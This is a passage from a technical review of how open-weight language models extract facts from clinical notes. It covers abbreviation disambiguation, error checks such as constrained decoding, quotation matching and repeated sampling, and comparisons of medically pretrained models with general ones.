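In 2024, Sivarajkumar and colleagues compared Llama 2 with the closed GPT-3.5 on a small sample of CASI that covered 11 acronyms in 55 notes. Llama 2's best accuracy was 0.88 and GPT-3.5's was 0.96, a gap of four or five notes. The two models tied at 0.88 with the simplest zero-shot prompt. GPT-3.5 moved ahead when the prompt added rules for recognising and expanding abbreviations, while the same rules lowered Llama 2's score to 0.82. They reported only accuracy, so the results do not show how either model handled rare meanings.

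Jia and colleagues ran a more demanding test. They rebalanced CASI so that the common meanings no longer dominated, which left 59 acronyms and 5,887 snippets, and used a zero-shot prompt. They also wrote MedLingo, 100 questions about jargon from MIMIC-IV that gave very little context, and used a one-shot prompt for these. Models had to write out the meaning.

| Model | Rebalanced CASI, zero-shot | MedLingo, one-shot |
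|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B (first generation) | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| LLaMA 65B (first generation) | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (closed) | not tested | 0.96 |

Llama 3.1 8B got about one in three answers wrong on both tests. Llama 3.3 70B did much better, and comparisons within the first LLaMA generation suggest that larger models learn terms that are rare in the training text. Size did not help with AVSS, which every model except Claude got wrong. A symptom extractor that cannot interpret AVSS misses the statement that the patient has no fever.

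The single MedLingo demonstration wrongly expands "creat" as "creatine". The blood test is for creatinine, a different substance. The mistake probably did little harm, just as a wrong answer in the demonstration did not hurt GPT-3 on pronouns.

### Finding acronyms with one model and expanding them with another

Aithal and colleagues tested small models that run entirely on an Apple computer. They used a zero-shot prompt to have general models find and expand the acronym in a sentence in one step. The test set had 2,026 sentences, each with one acronym. The last column shows ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the correct expansion.

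| Model, zero-shot | Acronym found | Expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's built-in model | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.89 | 0.66 |

General models were good at spotting acronyms but poor at expanding them. The team therefore used a general model to find each acronym and a medically trained one, MedGemma 1.5 4B or BioMistral 7B, to expand it. The expansion score rose to about 0.81.

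That figure measures only the second step of the pipeline, because the team gave the second model the correct acronym. The expansion test also used a larger set of 6,299 sentences, so the rise from 0.66 to 0.81 reflects an easier task and different data as well as medical training. The medical models still beat the general ones when both were given the acronym. Word overlap also gives some credit to wrong answers, as it did with the reasons for medical orders.

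Only 613 of the 6,299 sentences (9.7%) were overshadowed cases. A simple table of each acronym's most common meaning in this data would be right about 90% of the time, so the test is a weak measure of performance on rare meanings. The team selected the sentences from abstracts in PubMed, a database of medical research papers, by searching for runs of capital letters. This excludes lowercase clinical shorthand such as "ppx" (prophylaxis) and "d/c" (discharge or discontinue). *Medical Abbreviation Disambiguation with Large Language Models*, which tested GPT-4 and Llama models with zero-shot and few-shot prompts, also used text from PubMed abstracts.

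### German notes

Acronym disambiguation has been tested less in languages other than English. Kugic, Schulz and Kreuzthaler (2025), in *Embedding-Based Acronym Disambiguation Supported by Large Language Models in German Clinical Narratives*, used 500 snippets of about 100 characters from an Austrian hospital network, each containing AP, HT or VA. HT, for example, can stand for "Herzton" (heart sound). Zero-shot GPT-4 got 65% right, compared with the 98% it had reached on a subset of the English CASI data.

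Language is only one possible reason for the gap, since the three German acronyms are also highly ambiguous and 100 characters is little context. In an earlier comparison by the same group, GPT-4 was the best of four models, two of which were Llama 2 chat models. No comparable result exists for a current open-weight model. *Harnessing large language models for reliable automatic Charlson Comorbidity Index scoring* tested 17 commercial and open systems on German diagnosis lists and reported accuracy of up to 78.5%. However, the task was to calculate a score for a patient's other illnesses, so the result does not measure errors with abbreviations separately.

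### A blood test that became a visit

In the consultation data, Llama 4 Scout mistook the timing of a blood test for the timing of a follow-up visit. The annotators recorded a lab order described as "blood white blood cells two to three weeks", but Scout, with a one-shot prompt, output a follow-up visit described as "two to three weeks". Karim and Uzuner think such mix-ups are likely when several order-like statements occur close together. Scout also tended to split one order into several.

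The official scoring can hide this kind of mistake. Suppose the model had returned only that visit and a lab order for "complete blood work". The scoring program would have paired the true order with the visit, because they share four words, and counted the lab order as invented.

A clearer schema might help, but an abbreviation glossary would not, because every word in the phrase is plain English. The MEDIQA-OE format has no field for timing, so the annotators put it in the description. A hospital could add a timing field to each order and define a follow-up as an occasion when the patient will see or speak to a clinician again. A demonstration with a blood test due in two weeks and no visit would show the model that a future test is not itself a follow-up.

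### Glossaries

A prompt can define the hospital's abbreviations directly, as in this invented example:

```
Abbreviations in these notes:
AVSS = afebrile, vital signs stable
3/12 = three months
PT = prothrombin time (near a clotting result or warfarin);
     physical therapy (near exercise or mobility);
     patient (as the subject of a sentence)

If the note does not settle the meaning, copy the abbreviation
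and write "unclear" as its expansion.
```

A glossary is the best way to handle local shorthand, since one line gives the model a meaning it could not have worked out. If the glossary is long, code can include in the prompt only the entries that occur in each note.

Glossaries do less for abbreviations with several meanings. *End-to-end pipeline for automated heart failure diagnosis with clinical notes using SNOMED-CT* used separate dictionaries for English and German notes. One of its English sources lists 5,794 expansions for 3,758 abbreviations, an average of about 1.5 each, so some abbreviations still require a choice between expansions. The bracketed clues in the PT entry help with that choice, but someone has to write them.

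An incomplete glossary can also mislead a model. Kugic and colleagues point out that a list giving only "Herzton" (heart sound) for HT would not cover "5-HT Rezeptor", a serotonin receptor. A model using that list could record the receptor as a heart sound. The studies above did not test a glossary on its own with an open-weight model, so a hospital should compare its results with and without one.

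Some systems expand all abbreviations first. In *ACE-ICD* (2025), open models on a secure local cluster expanded acronyms to help a system assign diagnosis codes. If a hospital does this before extraction, it should also keep the original text. Otherwise, if the software wrongly replaces "MS" with "multiple sclerosis", the extraction model cannot detect the mistake.

### Note type and section

Telling the model that a note comes from a cardiology clinic can help it interpret ambiguous abbreviations. If 90 of every 100 uses of MS in that clinic mean mitral stenosis, the model should favor that reading even when the only other clue is "more tired". The record system usually already stores the clinic, so adding it to the prompt takes one line of code. The section heading can also help, since PT in a list of lab results is almost certainly prothrombin time. Jia and colleagues note that the section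 alone is enough to score well on some multiple-choice acronym tests.

Some cardiology patients also have multiple sclerosis, and a prompt line naming the specialty makes the model more likely to misread "MS" in their notes as mitral stenosis. The heading "Past neurological history" might prevent this error. Naming a general medical ward doesn't help the model choose between the two meanings, and naming a specialty doesn't explain shorthand the model has never seen.

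### Examples from the hospital's own notes

Retrieved demonstrations can show the model how local doctors use an abbreviation. The German study offers indirect evidence that real examples help. The team had GPT-4o write 300 snippets for each meaning of each acronym, then assigned each test snippet the meaning whose synthetic snippets it most resembled. Without real examples in the prompt, GPT-4o wrote full sentences and some nonsense words, and accuracy was 0.45 to 0.47. With two real snippets per meaning, its text looked more like hospital notes and accuracy rose to 0.67 to 0.69, about as good as asking GPT-4 directly.

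Demonstrations that do not match the note may not help. In Sivarajkumar and colleagues' test, every model was less accurate with two demonstrations than with the best zero-shot prompt, including Llama 2 (0.78 against 0.88). *Enhancing Large Language Models for Identifying and Prioritizing Important Medical Jargons* (Jang, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested models on picking out the terms in a note that matter most to the patient. Before fine-tuning, two randomly chosen demonstrations gave no advantage over a zero-shot prompt.

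Choosing demonstrations by general text similarity is risky because the most similar note may use the same abbreviation with a different meaning, which the model may copy. A safer method is to search the labelled notes for the abbreviation and include one example of each meaning. Reverse substitution can supply many of these examples with little effort. However, demonstrations cannot cover meanings that are absent from the labelled notes, and rare meanings are the most likely to be missing.

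### Permission to answer "unclear"

Sometimes a note does not give enough context to tell what an abbreviation means. *Efficient Standardization of Clinical Notes using Large Language Models* (2025) used GPT-4 to rewrite 1,618 physician notes with the abbreviations expanded, and concludes that models cannot resolve an abbreviation when the context is unclear or incomplete. Without an "unclear" option, a model will usually guess, and it will tend to choose the most common meaning.

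Small models can sometimes detect that an abbreviation is ambiguous. Aithal and colleagues give an example in which MedGemma processed a sentence comparing emergency department staff with "SP". Its reasoning listed a few possible meanings and ended with the conclusion that there was too little context to choose one. Asking for a confidence score is less useful, because models in the same study gave scores as high as 98% to wrong expansions.

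A model that is allowed to answer "unclear" may do so in cases it could have solved. Llama 3.1 70B similarly returned empty forms for valid reports on the Dutch brain scans. A hospital should therefore count how often the model answers "unclear" on labelled notes where a clinician can tell the meaning. If the output keeps the abbreviation as written, a reviewer can look at the "unclear" cases together and add missing abbreviations to the glossary.

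## Invented, missing and malformed output

A model can interpret a note correctly and still return a bad record. It may add a drug that nobody mentioned, leave out part of an order, or write text that the resolver can't parse. Software can catch many of these errors with checks that require no medical knowledge. Missing items are the hardest to detect, because the output contains nothing to check.

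### Errors in 425 medical orders

Llama 4 Scout returned about 425 orders for the 100 test consultations with a one-shot prompt. Karim and Uzuner had no test labels, but they could count errors that were visible without them:

| Error | Orders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No description | 20 | 4.7% |
| Description not in the transcript | 11 | 2.6% |
| Type outside the schema | 8 | 1.9% |
| Reason with no support in the transcript | 4 | 0.9% |

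The 11 descriptions are only a rough count of invented orders. Some may paraphrase what the doctor said, while other invented orders may use only words from the transcript. In the development set, Scout returned "email follow-up in one month" for a consultation in which the annotators had recorded only medication orders.

The invalid types were "surgery", "referral" and "null_type". A surgery may be a real instruction that the schema doesn't cover. "Null_type" is probably a side effect of the prompt's instruction to write "null" for anything missing.

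The official scoring partly hides these errors, because the program drops any order with an empty description or an invalid type before it calculates the scores. An invented order labelled "surgery" therefore does not affect the scores, but the same order labelled "imaging" lowers precision.

Scout also left out details. For example, it returned "blood work" for a white-cell count due in two to three weeks. Elsewhere in the error examples, the same blood test appears as two lab orders and a follow-up visit. If a consultation has one true order and the model returns three, one of which matches, recall is 1 but precision is 1/3, so the match score is 0.5.

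Models omit more when a text contains many items. The Japanese case reports averaged 29.8 entities per sentence, but zero-shot Llama 3.3 70B returned only 10.8, so it would have missed nearly two thirds even if every one had been correct.

A limit on output length, measured in tokens (words or parts of words), can also cause omissions. Han and colleagues first gave a fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B a limit of 900 tokens. It reached the limit on 86 of 433 sentences, which held about half of all the entities. Its recall was 0.58 on those sentences and 0.93 on the rest. Raising the limit to 4,096 tokens increased F1 from 0.83 to 0.91 without changing the model. The resolver had repaired the unfinished lists, so a user who looked only at the parsed output would not have noticed the problem.

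### Broken format

*Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models for Open Attribute-Value Extraction* (Neveditsin, Lingras and Mago, 2025) measured how often a standard parser could read the output of seven open-weight models. The tests used 105 hospital notes and two kinds of prompt, apparently both zero-shot: an open prompt for anything medically relevant, and targeted prompts for one category, such as medications. The table compares JSON with YAML, a plain-text format that relies on indentation.

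| Readable output | JSON, open | JSON, targeted | YAML, open | YAML, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.8% | 94.4% | 29.9% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 95.3% | 97.2% | 29.0% | 86.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.8% | 97.8% | 23.4% | 92.2% |
| Phi-4 14B | 100% | 100% | 44.9% | 97.8% |

A narrower request made the output far more readable, and JSON did better than YAML for every model. Many failures came from clinical shorthand, such as a blood pressure of 128/68, which is invalid JSON unless it is in quotation marks. Some models also repeated the same text endlessly. The team did not check whether the readable output was correct.

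Karim and Uzuner used comma-separated lines instead of JSON. A stray comment can make a whole JSON list unreadable, but it spoils only one comma-separated line. But a comma inside a field would split the field in two, as in the annotators' reason "significantly elevated white blood cell count of 23,000", so a vertical bar would be a safer separator. The counts of Scout's errors above do not include the lines that the resolver discarded.

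### Copied demonstrations

Balachandran and colleagues do not report how often the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma copied its demonstration, and basic validation can miss copied orders. A copied order that cites turns 45 and 51 of the demonstration can appear to have valid provenance, because most other consultations also have turns with those numbers. Code can flag any order identical to one in the demonstration, but it will also flag a real order that happens to match. Running the note again with a different demonstration can usually distinguish the two, because only the real order should remain. A hospital could also put a made-up drug name in the demonstration and search the output for it.

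### Unanswered prompts

Models sometimes refuse to answer or return nothing usable, so their scores depend on how researchers count the missing answers. In the NIH study of 29 conditions, the missing answers that Mukherjee and colleagues left out of the main scores made up about 4% of all responses and came mostly from four older models. The table shows these four models' zero-shot F1, first without the missing answers and then with each one counted as an error.

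| Model | Answers missing | F1, gaps left out | F1, gaps counted as errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1 14B | 65.0% | 58.7% | 5.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 31.0% | 45.4% | 17.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 30.8% | 54.3% | 22.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 30.7% | 28.4% | 18.4% |

For the other 42 models, the median drop was 0.6 percentage points.

The 5.4% figure is harsh because it treats a missing answer as a false positive whenever the patient did not have the condition. A hospital's software would more likely record a blank as "no". Recalculated from the published figures under that rule, Qwen 1 14B's F1 would be about 22% and its recall about 13%. Recording blanks as "no" would also be more dangerous in practice, because the table would look complete.

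A single accuracy figure can also combine invented content with omissions. In *Predicting Pediatric Urological Surgery Duration Through Multimodal Patient-Physician Feature Fusion*, a reviewer checked the data that a prompted Qwen-3 had extracted from surgery records for 500 cases. Entries with any invented content scored zero, and incomplete entries got partial credit. Average scores for the four fields ranged from 93.4% to 99.6%. An average of 93.4% could mean that about 7% of entries contained inventions, or that a larger share had small gaps.

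### Which checks catch which errors

Take the invented note about the diabetic man, who takes metformin, has stopped glipizide and is allergic to penicillin. Three checks would deal with five possible errors as follows:

| Error | Constrained decoding | Matching a quotation to the note | Checking that the quotation supports the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing closing bracket | prevents it, if the output stays within the length limit | no help | no help |
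| Status "stopped" | prevents it | no help | no help |
| Apixaban copied from the demonstration | no help | catches it | catches it |
| Penicillin listed as an active drug | no help | no help | catches it |
| Glipizide left out | no help | no help | no help |

### Constrained decoding and validation

Constrained decoding removes the tokens that would break the format before the model chooses the next one, as *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) describes. Suppose the model is filling in glipizide's status and gives "stopped" a probability of 60%, "discontinued" 30% and "active" 10%. The schema does not allow "stopped", so the software removes it and rescales the others to 75% and 25%.

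Restricting a model to a fixed list of values can hide errors. If Scout had to choose one of the four permitted order types for a surgery, it might label the surgery a follow-up visit, and the resolver would no longer reject the order for its type. Adding "other" to the permitted types lets the model avoid a wrong label.

In *Schema Enforcement and Structured-Output Stability in Locally Deployed LLMs*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had three models rewrite 70 admission notes and return the result as JSON. The task was editing, but extraction has the same format problem. With a zero-shot prompt alone, Mistral 7B returned valid output on the first attempt for 74% to 79% of notes, depending on the run. Once the team enforced the schema, all three models returned valid output for every note in every run.

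Schema enforcement did not necessarily improve the content. With it, Llama 3 8B kept a median of a third of the numbers in a note, fewer than with the prompt alone, although the prompt included an instruction not to delete clinical facts.

Models that write out their reasoning need the schema applied differently. When Han and colleagues applied it to the whole output of LLM-jp-4-32B, including its reasoning, the model's zero-shot F1 fell from 0.150 to zero. Letting it reason freely and constraining only the final answer gave 0.172. The output limit must also leave enough room for the reasoning. With reasoning on, Qwen3.6-35B used up its limit on 310 of 433 sentences, and its F1 was 0.022, compared with 0.300 with reasoning off. In a preliminary run, LLM-jp-4-32B reached the limit on 334 sentences because it filled its output with blank spaces, which JSON permits.

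Outside medicine, *Constrained Decoding* (2026) also found that free reasoning followed by a constrained answer works. On a letter puzzle, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 72.1% without the constraints and 73.5% with them, a difference well within the variation between runs. Large schemas cause more problems. In *ExtractBench* (2026), the structured-output modes of several commercial providers reduced the number of valid results from 107 of 210 to 77, partly because the providers rejected some schemas outright. A hospital with hundreds of fields to extract should probably split them among several prompts.

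Code can check the model's finished output and ask again if a record breaks the schema or cites a turn that does not exist. Retrying helped Mistral 7B only a little in Yang and colleagues' test, where 15 to 18 notes failed at first in each run and one retry fixed two to four of them. Where the instructions appeared also mattered for Llama 3 8B, which returned 12 invalid outputs in 700 attempts when they were in a separate system message, and 55 when they were in the same message as the note.

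A record that passes schema validation can still contain guesses. *Structured Transformation of Unstructured Prostate MRI Reports Using Large Language Models* validated the output of locally run models against a schema, but some models still tried to infer the prostate's dimensions.

### Matching quotations to the note

A prompt can ask the model to copy the passage that supports each item. Code then looks for that passage in the note. Before comparing the two, *EviGen* (2026) converts special characters to a standard form, replaces line breaks and repeated spaces with single spaces, and lowercases the text. Without these steps, a correct quotation could fail to match because the note has a line break in the middle of the passage.

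*EviGen* then scores how closely the quotation matches the most similar part of the note. Approximate matching allows small copying errors, but it can also accept a wrong dose. "Continue metoprolol 75 mg twice daily" differs from the same sentence with 25 mg in one of 37 characters, so the two are about 97% similar. Numbers should have to match exactly. Very short quotations are also weak evidence, since a word such as "pain" occurs in many notes.

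A quotation check does not catch an exact quotation that has been misinterpreted. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) gives examples from a dataset whose annotations needed cleaning. One annotation linked "He admitted that he had lost 10 lbs" to a hospital admission, and another linked the heading "DISCHARGE LABS" to a patient's discharge.

*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 222 questions about clinical guidelines. The models were instructed to attach an exact quotation to every claim, and a second model judged whether the quotation fully supported the claim. Software then searched the source for better quotations. The table shows results for three open-weight models, prompted without further training.

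| Share of claims | Has a matching quotation | That quotation gives full support | Full support after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 97.6% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 55.2% | 21.1% | 43.3% |

Kimi K3 quoted accurately but usually quoted too little to support its claims. Most of the claims had support elsewhere in the source, so a reviewer who saw only the quotations would have doubted many correct claims. The questions were about guidelines, so results on patient notes may differ.

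One way to test a quotation is to give the model only that passage and ask the original question again. If the answer changes, the passage was not enough. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) applied this test to general documents and found that about half of the models' supporting passages did not reproduce the answer.

Hooman, Nigam and colleagues (2026), in *VERGE*, searched clinical notes from Dallas for six warning symptoms of colorectal cancer and any family history of it. Code first matched quotations to the notes. A language model then judged whether each passage was about the patient, whether the finding was current and whether the text affirmed it. For each "no", the system also searched the note for terms that might point to a missed finding, one of the few checks aimed at omissions.

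Precision rose from 0.764 with a single prompt to 0.849 with the full system. Judging by the published scores, false positives fell from roughly 150 to 90 and recall stayed at about 0.70, so the search for missed findings seems to have added little overall. A rule-based program had almost the same precision, 0.846, but a recall of only 0.613.

A different approach is to restrict what the model sees. When *MIMIC-IV-Ext-22MCTS* asked Llama to list clinical events from discharge summaries, Llama returned "Male" for a patient whose summary recorded "Sex: F". The paper then had Llama identify events only in passages retrieved from the summary. This method misses any event outside those passages.

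### Repeated sampling

If a model invents an item by chance, it may not do so again. The code can run the same prompt three times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and keep only the items that appear at least twice. If a particular invention has a 10% chance of appearing in each run, and the runs are independent, it survives with this probability:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If each run has a 10% chance of error and the runs are independent, taking the majority answer from three runs lowers that chance to about 3% but requires three times the computation. But the runs are rarely fully independent. If the model misreads "MS" every time, all three runs agree on the wrong disease. In Yang and colleagues' test, Mistral 7B failed to return valid output for the same ten notes in all three runs.

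*Do I Really Know?* (2026) tested a rule that withheld the answer to a trivia question when the model's sampled answers disagreed. The rule reduced invented answers but also withheld correct ones, particularly with smaller models.

Using different models makes the errors less alike. The review *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* reports that requiring agreement between two closed models, GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus, cut invented output from about 2.5% to 0.25% in data extracted from research papers. Agreement is harder to judge in free-text fields. In *From API to Action*, four models agreed on the anatomical target of a treatment in fewer than half of the trials, yet experts found their answers 93.7% to 98.9% accurate. Most of the disagreement came from wording and from trials with no target to extract. The study also found a rare error that all four models made,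 which a vote among them could not have caught.

### Sending doubtful cases to a person

Hospital staff can't read every record, so the code has to select which ones they review. Failed validation, quotations that don't match the record and disagreement between runs are better signs that a record needs review than the model's stated confidence, which reached 98% on some wrong expansions of abbreviations. The rules-first workflow for embolism reports applies a similar filter before the model runs.

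The share of cases sent for human review does not measure how many errors remain. Hooman and colleagues' system sent 1.5% of its 4,033 labels (about 60) for review. The published scores imply that its output contained roughly 300 errors, about 210 of them missed findings, so at most one error in five reached a reviewer.

A hospital therefore also needs to check a random sample of the records that the code did not flag, including those where the model found nothing. If a clinician reads 100 of them in full and finds no errors, the error rate among unflagged records is probably below 3%. Each type of note needs its own sample, because a model that handles discharge letters well may still leave out half the findings in a nursing note.

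## Whether medically pretrained models do better

A hospital that will not fine-tune a model can still download one already trained on medical text, such as MedGemma or Meditron3. In most direct comparisons, this medical pretraining has either made little difference or worsened results. MedGemma is the main exception, but its measured advantage over the general model it was built from is small.

### What medical training adds and what it can damage

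Medical pretraining gives a general model medical vocabulary and facts, which should help it expand "EOMI" or connect levothyroxine with hypothyroidism. In Aithal and colleagues' tests, medical models expanded acronyms better than general ones when both were given the acronym.

Medical pretraining helps most clearly on exam-style questions. In *Large Language Models in the Clinic* (2024), medical models beat Llama 2 models of the same size on every reasoning test. Extraction depends less on medical knowledge, because the answer is usually in the note. In *Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models* (2025), models checked how completely papers reported their trials. BioMistral, Meditron and OpenBioLLM did worse than their general counterparts, possibly because most of the checks only required finding information in the supplied text.

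Medical training also changes the parameters that the original developers tuned to make the model follow instructions. If the medical training data contains few requests for formats such as a JSON list with fixed field names, the model may get worse at producing them. Xu and colleagues suspect such a trade-off in the Meditron3 models but did not test it.

The most extreme format failure was in a Lisbon study, *Can Large Language Models Reliably Extract Physiology Index Values* (Morgado, Valdeira and colleagues, 2026), which asked models to extract pressure measurements from 1,342 Portuguese reports on heart-artery imaging. MedLlama 8B returned unusable output for every report, with both zero-shot and few-shot prompts. Constrained decoding fixed the format, but MedLlama's best F1 was then only 0.29.

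Medical models can also have tighter length limits. Those built on Llama 2 accept only about 4,000 tokens, which leaves little room for a long discharge summary and a demonstration. Meditron3-Phi4 can read 8,000 tokens, but Xu and colleagues found that its medical training had cut its output to about 1,000 tokens, so a long drug table could lose its last rows.

### Medical models against their own base models

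The fairest comparison is between a medical model and the general model its developers started from. Dada, Koraş and colleagues (2025), in *Does Biomedical Training Lead to Better Medical Performance?*, prompted 12 medical models and their base models on up to six tasks, three with short texts and three with long records or discharge summaries. The table shows the change in average score, in points out of 100, for seven of the models. The exam column gives changes reported by earlier studies.

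| Medical model | Base model | Exam questions | Short texts | Long documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | Mistral 7B v0.1 | +4.1 | +0.3 | +0.7 |
| Med42-8B | Llama 3 8B | +0.5 | +2.5 | −1.4 |
| Aloe-8B | Llama 3 8B | +2.2 | −5.9 | −8.7 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | Llama 3 8B | −0.6 | −15.2 | −13.5 |
| Med42-70B | Llama 3 70B | +2.8 | −7.6 | −15.1 |
| Meditron3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | not reported | −2.8 | −15.0 |
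| Meditron3-70B | Llama 3.1 70B | not reported | −2.2 | −8.5 |

The paper's headline result is that 11 of the 12 medical models did worse than their base on at least one task. This is weak evidence that medical training hurts, because if it made no difference and each task were a coin toss, a model tested on six tasks would still do worse on at least one of them 98% of the time (1 − 0.5⁶). Stronger evidence of harm is that four of the ten models tested on all six tasks did worse on every one, which would happen by chance to only about one model in 64.

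Medical training helped mainly when the base model was weak. Most of the gains came from medical versions of Mistral 7B v0.1, and switching to a newer general model helped more than medical training had. On questions about long patient records, Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 57.4, while the best medical version of v0.1 scored 44.2.

Some of the largest losses came on questions where the model should have said that the patient's record did not contain the answer. Med42-70B scored 79 points below its base on these, and Meditron3-8B 52 points below. Extraction prompts that tell a model to write "not stated" rely on the same ability, so a model with this weakness might well make up a dose for the aspirin in the invented clinic note. Dada and colleagues also saw medical models repeat text endlessly and make up diagnosis codes by counting upwards. However, none of the six tasks required filling a schema,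 so the losses in extraction could be smaller or larger.

The zero-shot tests in Lausanne include two matched pairs, Meditron3-Phi4 with Phi4 and Meditron3 8B with Llama 3.1 8B. Both medical models scored lower than their counterparts on immunotherapy side effects, but there were few cases of each side effect and the confidence intervals overlap. Meditron3-Phi4 did better than Phi4 on kidney problems (0.35 against 0.22) but worse on diabetes (0.17 against 0.55) and inflammation of the pancreas (0 against 0.67).

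Xu and colleagues found that Meditron3 8B scored zero on identifiers because it gave the patient's name as "John Doe" in every document. They suspect that safety training taught the model to avoid real names.

The same team had clinicians check each model's English translations of 20 discharge letters. The clinicians found invented information in 11 of Meditron3-Phi4's translations (55%) and two of Phi4's, a gap too large to put down to chance even with 20 letters. But only two of Meditron3 8B's translations contained invented information, against one of Llama 3.1 8B's, so the problem seems specific to Meditron3-Phi4.

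*BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) made a much broader comparison, using the same 87 clinical tasks as the test of step-by-step prompting. With a zero-shot prompt, Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical scored 20.2, while plain Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.0. HuatuoGPT-o1-72B, a medical model based on Qwen2.5-72B, came much closer to its base model, scoring 41.0 against 41.6.

Five randomly chosen demonstrations helped several of the medical models more than most other models. OpenBioLLM-8B rose from 14.2 to 33.1, and the original Meditron-70B from 15.7 to 32.1. Gains this large suggest that much of these models' zero-shot weakness came from misinterpreting what answer was requested, which a demonstration can clarify. A zero-shot comparison may therefore exaggerate how much worse a medical model would be in a few-shot system.

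### MedGemma

The evidence for MedGemma is more favourable. Balachandran and colleagues report that it beat plain Gemma on every measure of medical order extraction, so they used it for all their prompting tests. They give no scores for plain Gemma, so the size of the gain is unclear.

Two other studies suggest that the advantage of medical pretraining is small. In Han and colleagues' zero-shot tests on Japanese case reports, MedGemma 27B's F1 was only about 0.02 higher than Gemma 3 27B's. In BRIDGE, MedGemma scored 40.8 zero-shot and Gemma scored 39.9, which was not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.12). With five demonstrations, MedGemma reached 52.0, the highest score of any open-weight model in the benchmark and close to GPT-4o's 52.6. Medical training may not explain this result, since Gemma 3 27B may have gained as much from the same demonstrations.

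A smaller MedGemma, with 4 billion parameters, also did well in Lisbon. Its zero-shot F1 for detecting which measurements a report contained was 0.880, compared with 0.878 for Llama 3 8B, 0.877 for GPT-OSS 20B and 0.776 for hand-written patterns. MedGemma matched models two to five times its size, which matters to a hospital with one modest GPU. But the team did not test plain Gemma 4B, so the result does not show whether medical pretraining helped. The task may also have been too easy to separate the models, since their scores were nearly identical.

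Morgado and colleagues found that constrained decoding cut MedGemma's zero-shot F1 from 0.880 to 0.517, while GPT-OSS's fell much less, from 0.877 to 0.723. A hospital that plans to enforce a schema should compare models with constrained decoding switched on.

### Comparisons that mix model generations

Other studies show larger gaps, but they compare medical models with general models from a different generation. The Strata study, *Human level information extraction from clinical reports with finetuned language models*, tested both kinds before fine-tuning. Its zero-shot exact-match accuracy varied widely between types of report:

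| Zero-shot | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama-3-8B-UltraMedical | PMC-LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast pathology | 42.9% | 27.6% | 4.8% |
| Kidney pathology | 75.0% | 44.4% | 23.6% |
| Prostate MRI | 28.5% | 75.4% | 21.5% |
| Bone marrow pathology | 76.6% | 9.2% | 17.0% |
| Average | 55.8% | 39.1% | 16.7% |

UltraMedical's large lead over Llama 3.1 on prostate reports probably has little to do with its medical pretraining. Mistral 7B, a general model, scored 76.9% on the same reports, so Llama 3.1 was the outlier and may have handled the prompt badly. The team wrote the prompts to get the best results from its open-weight models on development reports, but every model received the same prompts, and a prompt can work better for some models than for others.

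The bone marrow scores are even harder to interpret. That schema has only two questions, and a program that always answered "yes" to the first and "no" to the second would have gotten both right on 177 of the 218 reports (81%). All three models scored below that. UltraMedical's 9.2% is so low that the model probably misread a question consistently or answered in a form the code could not use.

Neither medical model was built from Llama 3.1. UltraMedical is based on Llama 3, and PMC-LLaMA on an even older Llama. The BRIDGE result, which compares UltraMedical with its own base, suggests that medical training hurt UltraMedical, but the 17-point Strata gap is not a clean measure of how much. PMC-LLaMA's low average illustrates how little exam-style tests reveal about extraction, since it had beaten Llama 2 13B on the reasoning tests.

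Corso and colleagues found a similar gap in the Italian lung-cancer records. Averaged over 11 fields, accuracy was 0.69 for Mistral 7B, 0.44 for BioMistral 7B and 0.27 for MedLLaMA 2 7B. Compression is unlikely to explain Mistral's lead over BioMistral, because the team compressed Mistral more heavily. The version difference might explain some of it, since the team used Mistral 0.3 and BioMistral is based on version 0.1. As in BRIDGE, demonstrations helped the medical model, raising BioMistral's accuracy on overall cancer stage from 0.32 with a zero-shot prompt to 0.59 with annotated examples from the hospital's records.

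*Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues, 2025) is the most relevant study for larger models. It tested 15 models on pathology and radiology reports in Dutch, English and Czech, and compared them using each model's best prompting method, from zero-shot to several few-shot and multi-step methods. The three medical models (Med42-70B, OpenBioLLM-70B and MedGemma 27B) averaged 0.73, while three general models with 8 to 27 billion parameters averaged 0.77, with overlapping confidence intervals. Two of the medical models are based on Llama 3, which is about a year older than most of the general models, so the gap may reflect age as much as medical training.

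A hospital may be choosing between an older medical model and a newer general one, because medical versions appear after their base models and a newer general model is often available by then. Comparing models across generations is a poor way to measure the effect of medical training, but it can still be a fair comparison of the models a hospital could download.

### Choosing a model

I would start with the best recent general model that the hospital's hardware can run. I would test MedGemma against it, ideally along with the matching Gemma model to show the effect of medical training. Based on the evidence, there is little reason to try older medical models such as PMC-LLaMA, MedLlama or OpenBioLLM, even if their exam scores look impressive. A medical model is most likely to help with notes full of unusual abbreviations, but a glossary in the prompt may help a general model just as much.

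Each model should get its own round of prompt revision on development notes, with the same demonstrations and time limit. The test set should include some long notes and some that lack the requested facts, because medical models failed worst on those. Counting unreadable outputs separately from wrong answers shows whether a low score comes from the format, which a better prompt may fix.

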